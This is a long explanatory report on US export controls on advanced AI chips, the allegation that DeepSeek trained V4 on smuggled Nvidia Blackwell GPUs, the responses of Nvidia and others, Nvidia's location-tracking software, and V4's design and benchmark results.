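BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement chapter of the regulations, forbids anyone, not just the exporter, to cause, aid or approve a violation, to conspire in one, or to act with intent to evade the rules. A freight company, a bank or a broker with a shell company in Singapore could be liable if it knew what it was helping to do.

Under the chapter, using a smuggled chip inside China is itself a violation if the user knows that the chip got there illegally. No person may "order, buy, remove, conceal, store, use" or otherwise deal in a controlled item knowing that someone has broken the rules in connection with it. Lawyers call this rule General Prohibition Ten. BIS restates it in *§ 764.7 Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported*, a provision about goods shipped to Libya, and adds that "no person" includes people and companies outside the United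 States.

DeepSeek could therefore be liable even if someone else had carried the chips across the border. If it bought Blackwell servers from a dealer in China, it would be hard to believe that it did not know they had been exported illegally, since its engineers had written about how the restrictions affected their own cluster. The same prohibition could apply if DeepSeek rented servers abroad that it knew the operator had obtained illegally.

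The official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips. Deleting such signs from a model's files is different from concealing a chip and is not obviously an export violation, but a prosecutor could use it as evidence that DeepSeek knew it had something to hide.

Criminal penalties require a willful violation and can include a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The rule on civil fines has no stated willfulness requirement. BIS can also cut a violator off from American exports. An exporter who had honestly misread the rule on subsidiaries would have a good defense against criminal penalties but a weaker one against a civil fine.

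All of this would be hard to enforce against a company whose staff and property are mostly in China. The Entity List is a more practical tool, and BIS does not always need to prove a violation to use it. In the May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned that it could list foreign companies for training models that might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if they had broken no export rule. A listing of DeepSeek would therefore not by itself show that the company used smuggled chips.

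### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS closed much of the rental route on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule, meaning one that it put into force before asking for public comments. BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, but its press release (BIS, 2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule's stated aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments.

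The main provision covers data centers outside the United States that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another embargoed country. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into such a data center, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) described the restrictions as covering data centers in embargoed countries. By the law firm's fuller account, they depend on where the customer has its headquarters, so they also cover a data center in Norway that serves DeepSeek.

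"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. At 36,000 TPP each, 333 B200s stay just below this limit. An operator would cross it with its 42nd eight-chip B200 server or its fifth GB200 NVL72 rack (about 2.9 million TPP each).

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster with about 32 million TPP, so renting its equivalent abroad would now require a license. But 333 B200s would fall within the limit, and on paper they could repeat V3's training run in about five months, compared with 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster.

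A customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading a job across several connected buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites that share resources and balance work over a network as if they were one. A company could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected providers, but would struggle to use them for a single training run because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

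The rule applies to chips already abroad as well as new shipments. If an operator bought Blackwells for European customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company to exceed the limit, BIS treats this change of use as a transfer that needs a license. This holds even if the operator had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made product does not exempt them.

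Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it. The rule still does not cover small rentals. It also does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips that stay there are never exported. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

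#### The five added countries

BIS also began to require licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, or transferred within any of those countries. Johnson reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. An exporter that could sell Blackwells to a Malaysian-owned data center without a license in February now has to apply for one, so BIS can review the buyer before the chips leave.

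The country license requirement does not apply if the final recipient or user is an American company or has an American parent, although the seller must report the transaction. An American cloud provider can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a country license. But it would need a license under the remote-access provision to rent more than 12 million TPP of that equipment to Chinese customers.

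In the same rule, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a worldwide requirement that the agency had not been enforcing.

#### Deadlines and early effects

Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". A separate 30-day exception covers some shipments already on their way. Another exception covers commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose which products or videos to show people. It would not obviously help a developer of language models. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the size of the limit and the method for adding up linked sites.

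Before the deadlines, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, according to a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz cited by Nanos and colleagues. They add that operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

### What the rules mean for the DeepSeek claim

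DeepSeek had released every version of V4 by 13 August 2026, three months before the remote-access rule took effect, so the older rules govern the official's allegation. Under those rules, proof that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips would not be enough to show that anyone had broken the law. Proof that the chips were in mainland China would nearly be enough, because there is no public sign that BIS ever licensed Blackwells for China.

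Past rentals abroad may still carry some legal risk. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. BIS may therefore judge such deals more harshly than its 2009 and 2014 opinions suggest, though the operators would have good grounds to dispute this.

| Route for Blackwell chips | Rules in February 2026 | Rules in December 2026 |
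|---|---|---|
| Direct shipment to China | The seller needed a license, and BIS presumed denial. | The same rule applies. |
| Diversion through a third country | The first sale often needed no license. Sending the chips on to China did. | Sending the chips on still needs a license. The first sale now needs one too in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient is American-owned. |
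| Purchase by a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary | The seller needed a license according to BIS, but some companies doubted that the requirement was still in force. | The seller needs a license, as BIS confirmed in May 2026. |
| Rental of chips abroad | The operator generally needed no license, unless it knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. | Supplying more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies needs a license. Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Smaller rentals generally remain open. |

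## Press reports of smuggled chips before the allegation

The claim that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips was already public when the US official spoke to Reuters. *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (The Information, 10 December 2025) reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwells. It cited six unnamed people "with knowledge of the matter", who said smugglers had brought the chips into China through data centers in other countries.

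Many outlets repeated the story, mostly without adding their own reporting. For example, *Nvidia says no concrete evidence yet in alleged DeepSeek GPU smuggling case* (Chang, 2025) cites Bloomberg and Tom's Hardware, which both cite The Information. A search finds many December articles about the alleged smuggling of Blackwells to DeepSeek, but nearly all of them rely on the accounts of the same six people.

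### From Southeast Asia to China

The alleged route began with a legal delivery. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, the servers first went to Southeast Asia, where staff from Nvidia or a partner company set them up in data centers and checked that they worked. Dealers later took the servers apart, got the hardware through customs under false pretenses and reassembled it in China. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the servers were dismantled after server makers had inspected the sites.

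Press reports called these sites "phantom data centers", a slightly misleading name, since the inspectors would have seen real servers in a real building. If the story is right, a clean inspection report proves only that the chips were there on the day of the visit. The manufacturer could have been deceived.

The Asia Business Daily's *Brought in Through Indirect Channels as Individual Components* also relays the claim that DeepSeek had been getting Nvidia chips through indirect channels for two years. Nvidia announced Blackwell only in March 2024, so those channels must have carried older chips at first. Tom's Hardware had already covered a separate allegation that DeepSeek was using shell companies to get around the restrictions and had obtained an unknown number of H100s.

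The accounts differ on who did the smuggling. The Information does not identify the smugglers in its opening lines, and The Decoder mentions dealers. Tom's Hardware wrote of DeepSeek's "involvement" in a smuggling ring, and by February Reuters was summarizing the story as saying that DeepSeek itself had smuggled the chips. The difference could affect DeepSeek's legal liability.

### Why smugglers would prefer eight-chip servers

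The smuggled machines were reportedly eight-GPU servers rather than 72-chip NVL72 racks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* reports that smugglers and their clients prefer machines like the HGX B200, Nvidia's eight-GPU design, because their smaller size makes them easier to move in secret. This describes the smuggling trade in general, so it may not apply to DeepSeek's own order.

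The Decoder adds that the smaller servers are easier to maintain, which would matter a good deal to a buyer with no warranty. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* reports that Nvidia told the Financial Times it provides service and support only for authorized products. An operator of smuggled hardware therefore has to find its own spare parts and do its own repairs. A fault in an eight-chip server disables at most eight chips, while a coolant leak in an NVL72 could stop many more.

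Eight-chip servers also suited DeepSeek because its engineers had written V3's training software for them. To limit the slower traffic between servers, they let each token use experts in no more than four servers, according to DeepLearning.AI's *How DeepSeek Did It*. DeepSeek could have used this scheme on eight-chip Blackwell servers with fairly few changes. An NVL72 would have been faster, but DeepSeek would have had to rework the scheme to benefit.

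The Financial Times had found a similar preference on the Chinese black market months earlier. According to Zuhair's *NVIDIA's GB200 "AI Servers" Are Reportedly Being Smuggled Into China*, the newspaper saw sales contracts and filings and concluded that B200 systems were readily available in China. Sellers also advertised GB200 systems, but the newspaper could not verify that any such cluster was in the country. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that GB200 systems could not end up in China because they weigh "two tons". His argument has some force for a full rack but does not apply to an eight-chip server.

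Chinese vendors were selling B200 servers openly, so DeepSeek would not have needed its own smuggling operation. DigiTimes put the price of an eight-chip system at 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), about 50% above the normal price.

### Blackwell and sparse attention

The Information's sources also said, according to The Decoder, that Blackwell chips were essential to DeepSeek's new model because they contain hardware that speeds up "sparse attention".

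Attention is the step in which a language model, while processing one token, weighs how relevant each earlier token is. In ordinary attention, the model does this for every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A text of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion pairs of tokens to process. In sparse attention, the model first selects the earlier tokens that look most relevant and attends only to those. If it selected 2,000 for each token, the number of pairs would fall to about 200 million, although the selection also takes some work.

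The Decoder defines sparse attention as activating only parts of the model at a time. That is closer to a description of mixture of experts, in which a model leaves most of its weights unused at each step. Sparse attention skips most of the text. DeepSeek uses both methods.

The argument for Blackwell is partly believable. Sparse attention makes a chip fetch scattered pieces of data from memory, and a B200 has more than twice the memory of an H800 and reads it more than twice as fast. But almost any large model would benefit from the extra memory and speed. The Decoder does not identify the specialized hardware. The feature Nvidia advertises as sparsity, which lets a chip skip zeros, is different from sparse attention, and Hopper chips also have it.

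DeepSeek had already built sparse attention into V3.2, which it released nine days before The Information's story, so an outsider could have guessed that the next model would use it. According to The Asia Business Daily, the sources also said DeepSeek was struggling to make the technique work in a larger model, which an outsider would have had trouble guessing.

They were right about the design, at least. Nvidia later described V4 as using "compressed sparse attention", one of several changes meant to cut the arithmetic for each generated token by 73% compared with V3.2. But that saving applies to running the model, and The Asia Business Daily describes sparse attention as a way to reduce inference costs. DeepSeek could therefore have wanted Blackwells to run the new model cheaply, whatever chips it used for training.

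DeepSeek's paper on V3.2 suggests a simpler motive. In a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, the company wrote that its model knew less than the leading ones and that it planned to close the gap by "scaling up the pre-training compute". For that it needed more chips or faster ones, but the paper did not specify which.

### The figure of 2,000 to 2,300 chips

PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) gives a more exact number, reporting that DeepSeek was using 2,000 to 2,300 B100 and B200 chips. It credits the figure to The Information.

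The PhoneArena article must date from about mid-December 2025. It places DeepSeek's rise to the top of the App Store, in January 2025, "early this year", and President Trump's approval of H200 sales "last week". Trump announced that approval on Monday 8 December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The article also mentions a recent $160 million smuggling case that Alleyne (2025) mentioned on 11 December in *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'*. Some stored copies of the PhoneArena article date from March 2026, which could make the figure look like new reporting that followed the official's claim.

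There is no sign of a separate report in March. The Information's list of its own DeepSeek stories has no entries between 9 January and 3 April 2026. The figure therefore comes from the December reporting, published about two months before the official spoke, so it can't count as later confirmation of what the official said.

PhoneArena may also have misreported the number. The other outlets that summarized the story said only "thousands" or "several thousand", and few people would call 2,000 "several thousand". The smaller figure could refer to one cluster or one batch within a larger total. There is reason to be careful with PhoneArena's other details too, because it wrote that DeepSeek had denied using Blackwells, while Chang and The Asia Business Daily both reported that the company had not responded.

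As a size for a training cluster, though, the number makes sense. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, almost the same count, and a B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H800 at the 8-bit arithmetic that V3 used. If all the chips were B200s (B100s are somewhat slower), the comparison looks like this on paper:

| | V3's cluster | 2,000 B200s | 2,300 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip servers | 256 | 250 | about 288 |
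| Equivalent number of H800s | 2,048 | about 4,550 | about 5,230 |
| Time to repeat V3's training | 57 days | about 26 days | about 22 days |

Such a cluster could do between 2.2 and 2.6 times as much work in the two months that V3 took. DeepSeek could have used it to train a noticeably larger model, or the same model on much more text. The servers would draw at most about 4 megawatts before cooling, and would have cost between $105 million and $141 million at the black-market prices DigiTimes gave. They would also make up less than 2% of the flow into China, even at the low end of the range in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

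None of this is evidence that the chips existed. DeepSeek had published the number 2,048 a year earlier, and someone guessing the size of its next cluster might have started from there. The upper figure, 2,300, does not divide evenly into eight-chip servers, so it is probably an estimate rather than an inventory count.

### The Wall Street Journal's account

In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal published a less detailed account that did not mention smuggling. In the story, which a blog reposted as *Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips* (2026), reporters Rafaelle Huang and Tracy Qu wrote that DeepSeek had tried to develop its new flagship model on chips from Huawei and other Chinese vendors. People familiar with the work told them that the results were unacceptable, so DeepSeek turned to Nvidia chips "for some training workloads" and then made progress.

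The reposted text does not identify the Nvidia chips as Blackwells or describe them as smuggled. DeepSeek could have gone back to the H800s it already owned, or rented newer chips abroad. The same story describes Chinese companies trying to get access to Blackwells in third countries and notes that such deals are generally considered legal. But The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model*, which summarizes the Journal's story, describes DeepSeek as switching to "allegedly smuggled" Nvidia chips. The writer may have taken the phrase from The Information's story. Anyone who read only the summary would think a second newspaper had confirmed the smuggling.

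The Journal's reporting gives some support to a narrower claim, that DeepSeek needed Nvidia chips for this model. In August 2025, The Information reported, citing three sources, that DeepSeek had chosen Huawei chips to train some of its models. According to Tom's Hardware, other reports that month said Huawei's servers had failed at the training work and DeepSeek had returned to Nvidia. The Journal's sources described much the same sequence of events.

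### What six unnamed sources add

Six sources are better than one if they got their information independently, but readers can't tell from the phrase "with knowledge of the matter" whether they did. If each source had a 30% chance of being wrong and had seen different evidence, the chance that all six were wrong would be less than 0.1%. If all six were repeating what one engineer had told them, it would still be 30%.

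The story also has two parts, and few people would know about both. An engineer at DeepSeek would know what chips the training software ran on but might not know how they entered the country. A dealer or a data-center technician might know about the dismantled servers but be guessing about what the customer did with them. The story may therefore have six sources overall but only two or three for any one part.

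The Information was well placed to find such people because it had covered DeepSeek closely all year. On 9 January 2026 it correctly reported that the next model would be called V4. It also reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that V4 would come out in the following weeks, but the preview did not come out until late April. DeepSeek may have changed its plans, but even well-informed sources can be wrong about a company's next model.

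| Account | Who said so | Chips | Number | How DeepSeek got them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, December 2025 | Six unnamed people | Blackwell | "Several thousand" | Smuggling through third countries |
| PhoneArena, December 2025 | The Information | B100 and B200 | 2,000 to 2,300 | Smuggling through Southeast Asia |
| The Journal, January 2026 | Unnamed people familiar with the model's development | Nvidia, type not given | Not given | Not given |
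| Reuters, February 2026 | One unnamed US official | Blackwell | Not given | The official would not say |

The official gave a probable location, Inner Mongolia, which does not appear in the summaries of the December story. This is a modest sign that the government had some information of its own. But The Information did not say where its six sources worked. If one or two were American officials, the government would partly have been confirming its own officials' claims in February.

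Readers soon used one account to fill gaps in the other. In the Reuters story, the official declined to say how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, while Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, spoke of Chinese companies' "reliance on smuggled Blackwells". He may well be right, but the smuggling claim still came from The Information's sources.

### Missing documents

No outlet appears to have published a document, serial number or photograph that connects DeepSeek to a smuggled Blackwell chip. None has named the data centers that supposedly received the servers first, or the dealers who took them apart. Nvidia called this kind of smuggling "far-fetched" and said it had received no tips about such data centers.

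Reporters have found physical or documentary evidence in related cases. The Financial Times had contracts and filings for its story about the wider black market. In October 2026, Liu reported in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava had found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to the network of state-owned China Telecom. That is a tiny number, but another security firm could in principle repeat the search.

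A purchase order could tie a Southeast Asian buyer to DeepSeek or one of its suppliers, and serial numbers from servers in China would let Nvidia look up the original customer. The Information's sources may have shown its reporters such evidence. If so, the outlet may have withheld it to protect the sources, since a document that only a few employees could open would help DeepSeek or the Chinese authorities identify them.

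## How Nvidia, DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy responded

Nvidia responded about a day after The Information published its smuggling report on 10 December 2025. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company had seen no "substantiation" of phantom data centers and had received no tips about them, then added, "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive."

Alleyne's article of 11 December was headlined *Nvidia Denies 'Far-Fetched' Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China's DeepSeek*, but Nvidia had not denied that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips. Its spokesperson did not mention DeepSeek and spoke only about one method of smuggling, the phantom data center. The whole statement could be true even if DeepSeek had bought servers from one of the Chinese vendors selling them openly.

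Nvidia's statement that it had seen no evidence counts against The Information's story only to the extent that Nvidia was likely to notice the smuggling. The story described smugglers who set out to fool inspectors. If a reader gives the story a 50% chance of being true and thinks such a scheme would have a 90% chance of escaping Nvidia's notice, learning that Nvidia noticed nothing should lower the reader's estimate only to about 47%.

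Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips in China, and proof of large-scale smuggling would have helped the people who wanted tighter controls. It also had a legal reason to say on the record that it had received no tips and would pursue any it got, because an exporter's liability depends partly on what it knew.

When Reuters asked about the US official's accusation on 23 February 2026, Nvidia declined to comment. In December it had cast doubt on a news outlet's unnamed sources. This time the accuser was a senior member of the administration whose approval Nvidia needed for its stalled H200 sales. That is enough to explain the change in its response, though Nvidia may also have learned something in the intervening ten weeks.

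### The embassy, DeepSeek and the Commerce Department

The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and the "expansive use of export controls". It did not deny that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips or say that the company had obtained them legally. The embassy could have made the same statement whether or not the allegation was true, and its staff may not have known which chips a private company was using.

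The embassy did not deny the February claim, but in July it did deny Kratsios' accusation against Moonshot. This difference doesn't show that the February claim was true. In February, diplomats had only a short time to answer a reporter's question about an unpublished accusation, and a general complaint was the safe reply.

DeepSeek did not answer Reuters. In an early version of the story, printed by Deccan Herald, Reuters wrote that DeepSeek and the Commerce Department "did not immediately respond". Reuters dropped "immediately" in a later version.

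DeepSeek's silence reveals little about which chips it used. If it had bought smuggled chips, a truthful answer would have invited sanctions. If it had rented Blackwells lawfully abroad, answering might have prompted Washington to close that route, as it largely did in November. If it had used only old H800s or Huawei chips, it would have had less to lose by saying so, which makes its silence very slightly suspicious. But DeepSeek often ignores reporters, and according to two outlets it had not responded to the December story either.

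PhoneArena's December article, by contrast, reported that DeepSeek had denied using Blackwells and had named two other chips, Nvidia's H800 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. This second-hand denial deserves little weight without DeepSeek's own words, especially as it conflicts with the other two accounts. DeepSeek had already disclosed that it trained V3 on H800s, so it could have been naming the chips used for the models it had released by then, not those it was using for the next one.

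DeepSeek's chief executive has apparently discussed Blackwell chips in another context. Saleem (2026), in *DeepSeek CEO Believes NVIDIA Is Now "Digging Its Own Grave"*, reported him as saying that China is short of computing power and that Nvidia's GB300 is superior, and equated one GB300 with four of Huawei's Ascend 950s. The article appeared on 23 July, a day after Kratsios accused Moonshot of using GB300s. The remarks don't show that DeepSeek had any GB300s, since anyone can make such a comparison from published specifications.

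The Commerce Department was best placed to confirm or correct the official's claim. It would have faced questions about why it had announced no case if it confirmed the claim, and would have had to contradict a senior colleague if it corrected it. Its later public remarks, in April and July, did not settle whether the claim was accurate.

### What Nvidia's location software can show

On the day The Information's story appeared, Nvidia also confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), the company had demonstrated the software privately but not yet released it, and installation would be optional for customers.

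The Standard's version of the story said the software would estimate a chip's location partly from time delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, is about 4,400 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 44 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow answer is weaker evidence of distance, because congestion can also delay a signal from a nearby chip.

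Nvidia later marketed the idea to customers mainly as a free maintenance tool. *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* (2026) describes a small program, called an agent, that an operator installs on each server. The agent reports power use, temperature, workload, faults and software versions to a service Nvidia runs. It cannot change anything on the server, and its code is public so that operators can check what it collects. According to TechSpot, the operator's dashboard also shows the chips' physical location.

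The service can also check a chip's identity, a process called attestation. The chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a digital certificate stored on the device. Nvidia compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. This makes it hard to disguise one chip as another. Attestation works on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper chips such as the H800.

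None of this works on a server without the agent. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reported that operators had to sign up for the service when it was new, and that Nvidia assured them its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". If that is right, Nvidia has no built-in way to find a smuggled chip once its new owner has wiped the server.

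| What happens to the chip | What Nvidia would probably see |
|---|---|
| The buyer never installs the agent. | Nothing |
| The buyer installs the agent, then a dealer disconnects the server and ships it to China. | The reports stop. |
| The new owner in China reconnects the server with the agent still running. | The reports resume from the wrong place. |
| The chip stays in Malaysia, and the operator rents it to a Chinese company. | Normal reports from Malaysia |

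The most useful signal would be many chips going offline at about the same time. If the alleged phantom data centers had installed the agent, hundreds of chips would have stopped reporting once dealers took the servers apart, and Nvidia could have sent someone to look. An operator might have an innocent explanation, such as a power failure or a move to another building, but it would have to show that it still had the servers.

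The tool was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia made it compulsory for some customers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company will require it of "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a narrower claim, that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to become official partners. By Nvidia's count, the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, which is not many compared with the hundreds of thousands Nvidia runs in its own cloud service.

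The software is unlikely to help with the DeepSeek claim, because any servers smuggled to the company in 2025 would have been sent before it was available. Nvidia had not released it when The Information reported that DeepSeek had the chips, and the general release in May 2026 came after the V4 preview.

### Nvidia's position in November and December 2026

On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* presented the forensic study of V4's weights. News coverage of the study does not appear to include a reply from Nvidia or DeepSeek. Nvidia could accept the findings without conceding that anyone smuggled chips, because the study does not establish where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them.

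Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and left the board that day, *Jensen out* reported (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026). He had faced an internal investigation into a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid investigation* (Revell, Kazin and Betz, 2026). Huang has said he does not believe she was a Chinese agent. The matter bears on export controls because she was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities are investigating over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

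Five days later, the board created a three-member committee to oversee export controls. Nvidia's trade compliance team now reports directly to it, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (2026). On 23 November the board unanimously brought Huang back. Stanciuc (2026), in *'I can't wait to get back to work'*, reports that the directors said input from the US government had made them confident he posed no national security risk. That assurance concerned only Huang and doesn't show where Nvidia's chips had gone.

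Nvidia announced, along with the tracking requirement of 30 November, that it would apply the new remote-access rule worldwide and keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the products were still there. It is also setting up a team to test the security risks of its products, services and customers.

Nvidia may have gone further in Southeast Asia. Chosun Biz reported that it halted server shipments there, but the report should be treated as unconfirmed until Nvidia or another major news organization backs it. Nanos and colleagues cite the report and add that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in the region that they cannot ship servers already ordered. Nanos and colleagues interpret Nvidia's halt as a sign that the company knows how risky the shipments are. The new license requirement is a simpler explanation, since a company without a license would have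 to stop shipping.

#### Huang before Congress

Huang had assured people for years that Nvidia's chips were not reaching China illegally. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* contrasts those assurances with his closed-door interview with House members on 1 December, when he mostly said that he did not know or did not recall. A senior House Republican said afterward that Huang had "recanted" his position that there was little or no smuggling (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*).

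Two days later, Huang made the admission in public (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold chips to computer makers and they had supplied finished systems to data centers and cloud providers.

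Huang's admission is better evidence than Nvidia's earlier reassurances because it hurts the company. It also removes one objection to The Information's story, since Nvidia's chief executive no longer treats the smuggling of whole computers as far-fetched. But Huang was speaking about smuggling in general and did not identify DeepSeek as a recipient. The claim about phantom data centers still needs evidence.

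Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that Megaspeed had not diverted any "to the best of my knowledge". Later proof of diversion would not make either statement false, because both are limited to what he believed or knew. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

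The committee was also worried about rented computing power. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. When another senator asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said it was hard to know who the final users were because "they're not my customers". He also acknowledged that some customers and countries might refuse Fleet Intelligence.

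Ignorance is a limited defense, because BIS forbids exporters to avoid learning the facts. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Huang's answers were true they amounted to "willful blindness". The strength of the defense depends on what the government had told Nvidia. Gioino (2026), in *'Troubling and potentially telling'*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show this, and the Senate committee expects Lutnick to testify on 17 December. If the department had warned Nvidia before December 2025 that buyers were sending servers on to China, Nvidia's statement that month that it had received no tips of phantom data centers would look very carefully worded.

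## The release of DeepSeek V4 and what its documents say about chips

DeepSeek released V4 on Friday 24 April 2026. Reuters had reported that the model could arrive within a week of the official's accusation, but it took two months. DeepSeek's announcement (DeepSeek, 2026) and *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model* (Muller, 2026) both give the date as 24 April. Nvidia lists 23 April, probably because morning in Hangzhou is the previous evening in California.

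The official is not on record as naming the model, but it was almost certainly V4. Reuters identified it as V4 in its follow-up story, and V4 was DeepSeek's next major release. The only other candidate is a February update that let V3 handle texts of up to a million tokens, which Baptista mentions in his Reuters story on V4's release. An update to an old model doesn't fit the official's description of a new one still to come.

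The April release was a preview. Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) confirms that the official version of V4-Pro followed on 13 August. According to a web page titled *DeepSeek v4*, the official version of V4-Flash, released on 31 July, had the same design and size as the preview, and DeepSeek had only repeated the post-training. Any chips DeepSeek used for that work are irrelevant to the official's February claim, so the preview is the better version for testing it.

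### V4-Pro and V4-Flash

The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two mixture-of-experts models. Both can handle a million tokens at once.

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
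| Experts per layer, besides the shared one | 256 | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 6 | 6 |

DeepSeek published the GPU-hours for V3 but not for V4. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes about six operations per active weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. By that rule, pre-training the two V4 models together took roughly 12 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 3.7 times as many as V3.

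DeepSeek could have done that much work in about seven months on the 2,048 H800s it used for V3, or in just over three months on 2,000 B200s. The real times would be longer, because the rule leaves out attention, failed runs and post-training. But sixteen months passed between V3 and V4, so the size of the new models does not show that DeepSeek needed Blackwell chips.

V4 alternates between two kinds of attention. In the first, compressed sparse attention, the model merges the stored data for every four tokens into one entry and attends only to the most relevant entries. For a million-token text, V4-Pro selects 1,024 of 250,000 entries. In the second, heavily compressed attention, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all of them, roughly 7,800 for a text of that length. Both kinds also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. For a million-token text, V4-Pro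 needs a tenth of the memory that V3.2 used for stored tokens.

The Information's sources said in December that DeepSeek was struggling to make sparse attention work in a larger model. DeepSeek acknowledges "notable instability challenges" during training, but traces them to the experts and the mechanism that assigns tokens to them. The sources may have heard about a real problem but attributed it to the wrong part of the model, or DeepSeek may have had both problems and reported only one.

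#### Results in April 2026

DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. In DeepSeek's own measurements, the model scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, against 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek also reported that it did better than its rivals in competitive programming, with a Codeforces rating of 3,206 against 3,168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. DeepSeek found it weaker in factual knowledge, with 57.9% of SimpleQA-Verified questions answered correctly, against 75.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

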